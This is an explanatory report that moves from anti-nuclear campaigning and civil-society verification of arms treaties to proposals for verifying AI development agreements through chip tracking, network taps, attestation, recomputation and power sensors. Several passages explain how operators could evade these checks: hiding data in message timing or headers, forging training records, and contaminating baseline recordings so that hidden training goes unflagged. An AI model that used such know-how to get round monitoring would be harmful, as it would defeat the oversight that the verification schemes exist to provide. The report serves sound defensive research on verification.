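There is better evidence that some institutions changed their rules. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Moving away from mass destruction* profiles 109 institutions with public policies on nuclear weapons producers. The treaty seems to have mattered in at least one important case. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its investments in nuclear weapons makers. One of its criteria was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate the product. The announcement came six months after the Dutch government cast the only vote against the treaty. However, Muñoz and Snyder report that governments and arms companies now press investors to finance defence, and that some institutions announced policy changes in the past year, although many kept their policies.

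Even a real sale of shares may not hurt the company much, because somebody else buys them and the company's income is unaffected. Refusing to lend to the company could hurt it more, but a company with decades of guaranteed government contracts is an attractive borrower.

The most common objection to ICAN is that no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or is close to joining. Norwegian People's Aid counts 473 more usable warheads than in 2017, when governments adopted the treaty. The treaty did not cause that increase, but it has not visibly slowed it either.

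Supporters reply that a ban can work indirectly, by making a weapon shameful to own and harder to finance. They often cite cluster munitions. The United States never joined the convention that bans them, yet Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, saying that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The comparison is weaker for nuclear weapons because Textron needed foreign customers, while a company that builds nuclear missiles usually sells them to its own government, which has already decided to ignore the stigma.

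Norwegian People's Aid also argues for patience, noting that the treaty has gained members at about the same pace as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, more than two decades after it opened. But the NPT let them keep their weapons, which the ban would not.

Some of the best evidence for the treaty's importance comes from its opponents. In October 2020, shortly before the treaty reached the 50 ratifications it needed, the US government wrote to countries that had joined and urged them to withdraw. Governments rarely do this over a treaty they consider irrelevant. The letter failed, and the treaty entered into force three months later. The US was presumably worried about the treaty's effect on its allies, where the indirect argument is most plausible. If voters in Germany or Belgium came to think that hosting American bombs was shameful,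 their governments might ask the US to remove the bombs.

The allies are currently moving the other way. Norwegian People's Aid finds that many umbrella states have taken on more nuclear roles since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. ICAN criticises all nine nuclear powers, but its campaign relies on elections, a free press and published accounts, so it has far more influence on US allies than on Russia or China.

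### The first review conference

TPNW members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, 75 countries had ratified the treaty by then, and 26 countries that had signed but not ratified it also attended, along with 46 observers. The report adds these up to almost 150 countries, which seems to count every member as attending. That would be a big increase from March 2025, when the Arms Control Association counted 55 members at the previous meeting.

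All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the meeting. Japan and every NATO member also stayed away, Jiji Press reported. Germany, Norway and Belgium had sent observers to the first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, so in this respect the treaty now has less engagement from the countries that stigma was supposed to influence first.

The conference adopted a declaration, which the NPT's members had failed to do in May. The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. Agreeing on this was easier because no nuclear powers took part. The most practical result was a UN-managed programme for people harmed by nuclear tests, which will match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer help. Members put off creating an international trust fund for victims and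 set up a committee to work on it. They will meet again in November 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

Parke said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims that same week. The timing suggests a link, though test veterans and their families have lobbied both governments for decades. Neither step affects any weapon in service.

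The declaration also warns that AI in nuclear command, communication and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", and it calls on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these promises included a way to check compliance. Satellite images cannot show what software an early-warning centre is running, and an officer can make the final decision while AI selects everything the officer sees.

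## When have private groups checked compliance themselves?

Campaigners have checked compliance with the 1997 landmine convention every year since 1999, because the governments that wrote it created no inspectorate. In 1986 an American environmental group put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, with Soviet permission. Other researchers, working without permission, helped to expose a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and hundreds of missile silos in China. Compliance checking by non-governmental groups is called civil-society verification. These groups looked for the weapons themselves, whereas ICAN's research mostly tracks money and policies.

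### Keeping watch on the landmine ban

The governments that negotiated the landmine convention cared more about an unconditional ban than about verification. Human Rights Watch quotes a diplomat who recalled that most of them wanted to make a breach so politically damaging that nobody would attempt one. Members have to destroy their stockpiles within four years, clear their minefields within ten and report on their progress every year. The convention did not assign an independent body to check those reports.

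The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) created the Landmine Monitor in 1998 to check compliance with the mine ban treaty, and published the first annual edition in time for the treaty members' first meeting in May 1999. The project, now the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, calls itself the "de-facto monitoring regime" for the bans on both weapons. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states that the project is not "a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime".

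Mary Wareham, who helped set up the Monitor, describes its methods in a chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006). Most of the researchers come from the campaign's member groups, and many work in their own countries, where they know which officials to ask. They read government reports, press coverage and parliamentary records, and they interview diplomats, aid workers, mine survivors, and soldiers or rebels who want to stay anonymous. The Monitor does not send them into war zones. If the editors have evidence of a serious violation, they write to the government before publishing, and they post late replies in full online. A committee that includes five non-governmental groups now reviews the text.

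The Monitor may be biased, since most of its researchers are also campaigners and most of its money comes from governments it has to judge. Its treatment of Ukraine is somewhat reassuring. Most of those governments support Ukraine in its war with Russia, yet according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the Monitor accuses Ukraine in its latest edition of acquiring, producing and using antipersonnel mines in violation of the convention.

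The Monitor's best-documented success concerns Turkmenistan. The convention lets members keep only the minimum number of mines "absolutely necessary" for training people to clear them. In February 2004 the Monitor's fact sheet, *Mines Retained for Training and Research* (Human Rights Watch, 2004), ranked countries by the number they were keeping. Turkmenistan came first with 69,200, about a quarter of the world total, which the fact sheet called "likely illegal". Other members had also objected. In June the government's *Presentation on the implementation by Turkmenistan of the Convention* (2004) announced that the army had destroyed 60,000 of them and would destroy the rest that year.

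Turkmenistan also invited campaigners to watch, and they discovered that the true number was 572,200. The government had counted containers of small air-dropped mines as single mines. Its own list shows how much this mattered. Of the 69,200 items, 7,000 were containers of one type and 2,000 of another, and the Monitor's figures for the whole stockpile imply that these held 72 and 4 mines each:

60,200 + (7,000 × 72) + (2,000 × 4) = 572,200.

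Thirteen per cent of the items held nearly 90 per cent of the mines. The campaigners had spotted the excessive number in an official report, but they learned the real number only when the government let them in. Turkmenistan finished destroying the mines on 11 November 2004, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019).

Governments sometimes supply evidence that contradicts their own claims. Nigeria's army said in 2001 that it had no antipersonnel mines left. The following year, Nigerian officials showed other members photographs of the wreckage from a fire at an ammunition depot in Lagos, and the Monitor's researchers noticed mines in the photographs. Nigeria later declared a stockpile of 3,364 mines.

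Yemen is the clearest case of a member admitting that its forces had used the weapon. Researchers reported that the Republican Guard had laid thousands of mines near the capital during the 2011 uprising, and the ICBL wrote to the government about them. The government promised an investigation in *Yemen Response to AP Mines use in Yemen during 2011* and acknowledged a violation in a November 2013 communiqué (Government of Yemen, 2013). No member had admitted using mines before, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). The admission was probably easier because the president whose troops had laid the mines was out of office. The other members welcomed Yemen's promise of a final report by the end of 2014, according to a document of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Rebels seized the capital in September 2014, before the report was due.

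Uganda was less forthcoming. The Monitor reported serious evidence that Ugandan forces had used mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000, and Uganda agreed to investigate. It later said the investigation was complete but it would not publish the results. Wareham could not tell what other members had done about it, if anything.

The Monitor also struggles to establish who laid a particular mine. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of planting mines that had injured Thai soldiers on their shared border. Cambodia denied it and said the mines were old. A British mine expert told Reuters that, judging by photographs, they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to seek clarification from Cambodia under Article 8 of the convention, a procedure that no member had used in its first 20 years. Cambodia replied in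 October. More than a year later the Monitor still listed the use of mines there as unconfirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Under Article 8, members can also vote to send a fact-finding team to the country concerned, which is the sort of access that the dispute needs and the Monitor cannot obtain.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

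In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it thought the Soviet Union could cheat by setting off explosions too small for distant instruments to detect.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) proposed testing how well instruments inside the country would work. On 28 May 1986 its chairman signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and three near the American one in Nevada. Both parties had political aims. The Americans wanted to show that verification was no longer an obstacle to a test ban, and a leading Soviet scientist gave much the same reason for approving the project (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

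Seismologists from three American universities had the first station running by 9 July. It was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that the team first used portable instruments to look for quiet spots, and that by November workers had built three permanent stations on granite hills. The stations had boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to keep some of the sensors away from surface noise. Soviet staff were to live at the stations, while the Americans worked from a headquarters in the town of Karkaralinsk and visited occasionally.

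Until then, the nearest data had come from Iran, Afghanistan and India. According to a grant summary on Grantome, waves travelling from the test site to those countries crossed geologically active regions, which can distort them. The new stations picked up much clearer signals. Two weeks after the first one opened, it recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away, including vibrations of at least 30 cycles per second. High frequencies like these usually fade over long distances, and some seismologists hoped to use them to detect small or muffled explosions.

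The stations also bore on an American accusation. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The evidence was seismic. An explosion's magnitude m depends on the logarithm of its yield Y in kilotons, and seismologists have since settled on formulas close to these:

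- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that reading into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit, and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of a violation. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less of the waves' energy than the rock under Nevada, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude. Seismologists had suspected this for years, and Berger and colleagues hoped that measurements on the spot would reduce the uncertainty. In its 1988 study of test monitoring, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, mainly examined how accurately seismologists could estimate yields and how small an explosion they could detect and identify with confidence.

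In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site to test the stations. They could measure high-frequency waves at least 400 miles away. In a similar trial in Nevada the next year, the limit was about 250 miles because the rock there is so fractured. Thomas Cochran, the project's co-director, concluded in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* that the Soviet Union would find a test ban harder to monitor than the United States would. An agreement that gave each side the same number of stations would therefore have left the Soviet Union less confident than the United States.

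However, when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it had the stations switched off during its tests. A working treaty could not allow that. The project showed that sensitive instruments could run in Kazakhstan with foreign scientists present, and how well seismic waves travelled there, but not that the Soviet government would let anyone measure its nuclear tests.

The two governments took that step themselves in 1988. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American government preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and inspectors can work out the yield from how fast the cable shortens. This method needs no assumptions about rock hundreds of kilometres away, but the host has to let foreigners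 work beside the bomb. The governments then agreed on verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which entered into force in December 1990.

It is hard to say how much credit the NRDC deserves for this. The governments were already negotiating about testing, and the American method did not come from the private stations. But after the summer of 1986, Soviet officials could hardly argue that allowing American scientists with recording equipment near the test site was an intolerable risk.

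The NRDC also released a study of American testing that found seismic evidence of 71 small, previously secret tests in Nevada. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Seismic Study Finds Secret Nuclear Tests*, Cochran took this as a sign that a militarily significant test programme would be difficult to hide. That is probably right, although such a study can't show how many tests the instruments missed.

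### Finding what nobody announced

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, obtained commercial satellite images of the site. In December they published the images and concluded that Natanz was probably a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges.

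IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Natanz plant in February 2003 and found more than a hundred centrifuges installed, and huge underground halls meant for tens of thousands. Building the plant in secret may not have broken any rule, because Iran's arrangement with the agency at the time required it to give details of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors uncovered the violations afterwards, when they started asking questions and established that Iran had failed to report uranium it imported in 1991.

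Natanz is a doubtful example of successful private detection, though it is often cited as one. American intelligence agencies apparently knew about the site already, and some analysts suspect that a government passed the information to the exiles. Albright and Hinderstein's part is easier to defend, because anyone could check their reasoning against the same images. The exile group has also been badly wrong. In 2015 it announced that it had found a secret enrichment plant under Tehran and showed a picture of its heavy door, but other private researchers traced the picture to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes.

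Researchers found China's new missile silos without an informant. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a student working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, searched commercial satellite images of China's northern deserts. He knew from a training site that China covers missile silos with inflatable domes during construction, and he found about 120 such sites near the city of Yumen, in a grid, roughly three kilometres apart. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, and another researcher soon identified a third in Inner Mongolia. The three fields have about 320 silos in total, compared with the roughly 20 that China previously had for its long-range missiles.

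US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, remarked that the public had now discovered what the command had been saying all along. It had not published the locations, so the private researchers gave everyone else a way to check an official warning. But the images could not show how many of the silos held missiles. Some analysts thought that China might move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an enemy would not know which ones to attack. In 2023 the Pentagon, which had secret intelligence, reported that China had loaded at least some of the silos.

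Ten years earlier, another group of students had produced a much worse estimate. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, spent three years with them studying the tunnels where China hides its missiles. They translated military documents, watched Chinese television and searched satellite images. The tunnels were real, and Chinese state media had reported that they were about 5,000 kilometres long. But Karber suggested in 2011 that they might hold as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were in the low hundreds.

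Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads through Chinese websites to internet posts from the 1990s that had no identifiable evidence behind them. At 4 kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads would also need 12 tonnes, and independent researchers estimated that China had produced about 2 tonnes for weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's arsenal in the low 200s.

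Private experts exposed the mistake within weeks, so in one sense open research corrected itself. But by then the study had circulated among senior Pentagon officials, and Congress later ordered the military to report on the tunnels. The students' method was similar to Eveleth's, but they inferred a number that could not be determined from the tunnels they saw.

The latest Landmine Monitor is more careful with evidence of this kind. It says that images which researchers matched to places in Iran indicate that American forces "may have used" antivehicle mines there in March 2026, as Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports. (The convention bans only antipersonnel mines, and the United States is not a member.)

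### What private checking depends on

Private groups can check compliance more easily when violations leave traces they can find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out craters, rock slides and heaps of excavated material in satellite images of old nuclear test sites. Landmines are easy to hide, but they injure people, and survivors and hospitals can report the injuries. Stored warheads are harder for outsiders to detect because they neither change the landscape nor injure anyone.

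When satellites and sensors can't show enough, researchers need witnesses who can speak safely or a government that will let them in. Wareham reports that governments have turned away only a handful of campaigners from the destruction of their mine stockpiles. But a government that has decided to destroy its stockpile in front of the press has little to hide. The *Landmine Monitor 2025* says that nobody can systematically document who is laying mines in Ukraine, because researchers can't reach the areas where there is fighting.

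Private groups need a clear rule before they can call what they discover a violation. Turkmenistan's 69,200 mines were embarrassing because governments had broadly agreed that "the minimum number" meant hundreds or thousands. No treaty limits how many silos China may build, so the military build-up Eveleth found was not a violation.

Money matters most for work that has to continue for years. Private foundations, including MacArthur and Carnegie, paid for most of the American share of the Kazakhstan project, which was enough for an experiment but not for a permanent network. The Landmine Monitor has lasted for 28 editions, and in its early years the annual report alone cost more than $1 million. But it has shrunk from 110 researchers from 93 countries in 2004 to a network of "more than a dozen" covering just over 30 countries for the 2025 edition. Wareham was already warning in 2006 that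 combining research with campaigning had exhausted many people, most of whom earned little or nothing. Donors can also choose which research to fund. The US government helped fund the 2025 edition, but only the research on subjects such as casualties, clearance and aid, not the checks on whether governments are obeying the ban.

Even good evidence has little effect unless a government is prepared to act on it. The IAEA had the right to follow up what private researchers had published about Natanz, and governments were ready to press Iran to let it in. Publicity alone was enough for Turkmenistan, which had little use for the mines it was giving up. Ukraine says it needs mines to hold off an invasion and has declared the convention suspended, so researchers who report that it is making and using mines are not exposing something it hoped to hide.

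## What could inspectors measure in AI development?

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with AI chips, which few firms can make. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and inspectors can count them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also considered monitoring other things developers need, including electricity, data and algorithms. But electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to search almost everywhere.

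### From a count of chips to a limit on training

The size of a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the developer uses 40 per cent of their capacity, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The run then performs

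10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

At $30,000 each, a 2023 price for the H100, the chips would cost $300 million.

Inspectors can count the chips, look up their speed and work out how much time has passed. It is harder to find out what the chips were used for. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that also appears in the European Union's AI Act. A run of that size would take about a third of this cluster's time over the 90 days. If inspectors could confirm that the chips spent 70 per cent of their time on permitted work, the remaining 30 per cent would fall just short of the time needed for a violation. But if engineers managed to use 50 per cent of the chips' capacity, they could fit a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into the unexplained time.

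In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same forbidden run would take only 3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would have to account for at least 97 per cent of it. The IAEA has a similar problem at large reprocessing plants, where a measurement error of 1 per cent can amount to several bombs' worth of plutonium.

### Keeping track of the chips

These sums are useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking the chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. A developer might spread a training run over many sites, but the chips all come through a narrow supply chain.

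The simple way to track AI chips is to send inspectors to data centres to count them and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. The more advanced way is to estimate each chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. Operators might prefer this method because it reveals only a rough location and no foreigner has to enter the building. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from where the chip was supposed to be.

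Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips to track them from the factory until they are destroyed. If an owner had secretly moved 5,000 out of a million registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 600 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a register of them. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

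### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and divided the job into four questions:

- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the operator's known data centres do anything else?
- Does the operator have data centres that it did not declare?

A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever inspectors were worst at answering one of the four questions, so a system is only about as good as its weakest answer. The report proposes six "layers" of checking, each meant to cover all four questions.

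| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that a chip runs | Chips that the owner cannot tamper with unnoticed | False declarations and undeclared work. Chips that lock themselves could also stop hidden data centres from working |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Recording devices that both sides have examined, and a way to read encrypted traffic | Traffic that does not fit the declared work |
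| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors on chips or racks, and trusted computers to rerun some of the declared work | Large amounts of unexplained computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Regular private contact with inspectors, and protection from retaliation | Any violation that a willing employee knows about |
| Interviews | Employees' answers, and contradictions between them | Access to staff, and agreed limits on the questions | Violations whose participants lie badly |
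| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | A capable intelligence agency, but not the other side's consent | Any violation, including hidden data centres |

The two layers that use taps and sensors would rely on tracking chips, or on locked servers, to deal with hidden data centres.

The first layer depends on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed certificate of what it has computed. The chip starts up only with approved system software. This software records which code, data and model produced a result, then signs the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot read. A related feature, confidential computing, lets inspectors test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic.

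Inspectors would learn more from the chip layer than from any other, but the owner keeps the chip in its own building and can spend years trying to break into it. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that Intel and AMD use for this kind of protection. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

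*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that anyone who relies on these features has to trust the company that made them, which is true even if the chip has no known flaws. In an agreement between the United States and China, that would mean one government trusting the other's chip industry, or both trusting a third country's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation still needs research before governments could use it for this purpose, although the H100 already has a version of it.

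The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might talk. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. Baker and colleagues add that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs, although some might still be involved. If AI companies are as close to automating their research as they say, there could be fewer potential whistleblowers at the time inspectors most need them.

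The report calls its six layers "largely independent". Employee disclosures do seem independent of the machines, since an engineer can report a secret training run even if every sensor has failed. Network taps and sensors seem less independent of each other, because both require secure buildings, trusted computers for analysis and some way of finding hidden chips. A failure in any of these could weaken both layers.

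### Checking the work by doing it again

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early full proposal for verifying AI training whose title refers to a Google DeepMind model. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights. The developer would keep detailed records of each training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check that the recorded training produced the snapshots. Governments would track the chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

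Later proposals keep the reruns and the chip tracking, but many of them move the recording out of the chip and into separate equipment. They also cover inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, assumes that rival governments will never agree on a chip they both trust. The system is meant to work with existing AI chips and ordinary components. In outline, it would work like this:

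1. The operator declares what its chips are doing, including the models, data and code.
2. Inspectors put taps on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the contents. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
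4. The operator loads that data and the model into a sealed group of computers, which repeats the calculation.
5. The computers compare the new result with the recorded one. Only a verdict in an agreed format leaves the room.

The operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors want, because changing even one character would change the hash. The random canister openings at Votkinsk worked in much the same way.

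If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. Inspectors who check 3,200 records have a 96 per cent chance of catching it, whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. If the operator misreports only one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

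Reruns of training need more equipment than reruns of a chatbot's answers. Inspectors would start from a saved copy of the partly trained model and repeat the training up to the next saved copy. They would need about 100 trusted chips to rerun, at the original speed, 1 per cent of the 10,000-chip run described earlier. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might be able to pass a partial rerun with invented records of training it never did, so inspectors would need further tests for forgeries.

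Two computers can do the same calculation and get very slightly different answers, so the protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes two comparisons. The hashes must match exactly, which shows that nobody has altered the records, but the recalculated numbers only have to agree within a tolerance. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest operators to pass but tight enough to leave dishonest ones little room to hide anything. Setting the 50 per cent margin for neutron readings under the INF Treaty involved the same kind of choice.

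### What the taps can and cannot catch

A tap on the outside connection is meant to stop an operator from getting a forbidden model out of the building without leaving a record, but it cannot stop the operator from training one inside. The tap would be a serious obstacle for a company that wanted to sell the model, but less of one for a company that wanted to use it inside the same data centre. Guards would also have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk.

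Taps on the cables between chips could reveal the training itself, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside connection would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre, while internal optical taps would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million for the outside taps and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Inspectors would probably have to record random samples of the internal traffic because there is so much of it. The short copper cables inside a rack are even harder to tap and would need new or modified equipment from chip or network suppliers.

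An operator might also hide information in traffic that looks normal, for example in the timing of messages or in parts of their headers that can hold any number. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to prevent this. It would even out the timing and overwrite the free parts of the headers with random numbers that the operator and the inspectors had both helped to generate. Optical splitters, which have no electronics to tamper with, would let the operator see everything the gateway sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

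### What inspectors could do without new technology

At Votkinsk, American inspectors relied on simpler checks until their X-ray scanner was running. Scher and Thiergart similarly argued in 2024 that most of the AI verification methods they had reviewed needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. If chips have no built-in way to verify their location, inspectors can count them in person. If sensors alone cannot identify what a chip is doing, the operator could temporarily let inspectors see its code so they can learn what permitted work looks like in the sensor readings.

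One of their more promising ideas is to let chips communicate at full speed within groups of, say, 128, but give each group only a very slow connection to everything else. A slow connection is enough for sending text to users, but not for the data that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model in the usual way. On its own, a group of 128 chips at the speed assumed above would take about six years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. Training methods that exchange less data would make this limit less effective.

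Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Governments would have to admit inspectors, which may be the hardest part, and better technology would not remove that requirement. Cankaya's design, for example, relies on continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, how the cables run and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. The main advantage of the technology is that inspectors would learn fewer secrets.

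### How far the tests had got by late 2026

The best experimental results concern power sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model. A program learned the current patterns of the declared work, either inference or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. Although it was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

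Kimpson then ran the program continuously. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if 100,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need a way to combine or filter the readings.

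The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to signal a problem. It would still have passed a simple test, because it detected undisguised training. Inspectors would have to closely watch the operator make the first recordings, much as both sides oversaw the benchmark readings under the INF Treaty.

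Other researchers have trained programs on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity on an H200 chip. According to Kimpson, their program distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen. Against one unfamiliar disguise, its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, though a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent. These are good results for single chips, but they do not show that sensors could measure the total work of a data centre, or that they would catch an operator who had studied the detector and adjusted the disguise.

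Recomputation is at an earlier stage. The engineering firm Amodo Design is building a pilot on one rack of H200s that combines network taps with a method for checking reruns despite small numerical differences. Amodo describes the pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, its response to the July 2026 appeal from AI company employees, but has not reported any results from it.

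Amodo Design has started to test a supporting technique, in which inspectors would ask an operator to wipe a computer's memory and prove it had done so, leaving nowhere to keep undeclared models or data. After the firm's first experiments with Nvidia H200s, its paper *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Most of that time would be spent writing to disks, and without them the estimate is 43 minutes. A full wipe every week would take each machine out of service for about a seventh of the time, which few operators would accept.

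Lucid Computing, a start-up, plans to combine several verification methods and have outsiders attack them. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with a total of 16 H100 chips. The equipment is supposed to confirm where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared jobs and which model they have loaded. The institute will design the attacks and keep the plan from Lucid, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. Amodo writes that the testbed is already operating, but Lucid's account presents the project as just starting and gives no results.

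Lucid aims to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would be useful on 16 chips, but in the cluster of 100,000 chips considered earlier, a 10 per cent error could hide three training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to a cluster of that size.

Lucid also reports that Amodo, which grades progress across the field, considers the algorithms well advanced but rates physical inspection, the installation of taps and the security of the computers used for reruns as not on track. Nobody had started attacking a recomputation system to look for weaknesses. Some of the people who might do this work have begun to meet. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May workshop on ways for outsiders to gather trustworthy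 evidence about AI systems. Lucid offers researchers free access to a test site in a Californian data centre, but the site has only one cabinet so far and Lucid does not guarantee any AI chips.

Lack of money may be part of the problem. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100 chips, for research on secure devices that could be attached to AI chips to enforce or verify rules.

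## What would monitoring of AI development miss?

Inspectors could miss a forbidden training run because it used chips they did not know about or was smaller than the runs they were looking for. They could also monitor an entire run and still not know what the finished model can do. Hiding chips and scattering training mostly make cheating slower and more expensive. Better algorithms and copied weights are more serious, because they can make a limit pointless even if the inspectors do their job perfectly.

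### Undeclared data centres and chips already sold

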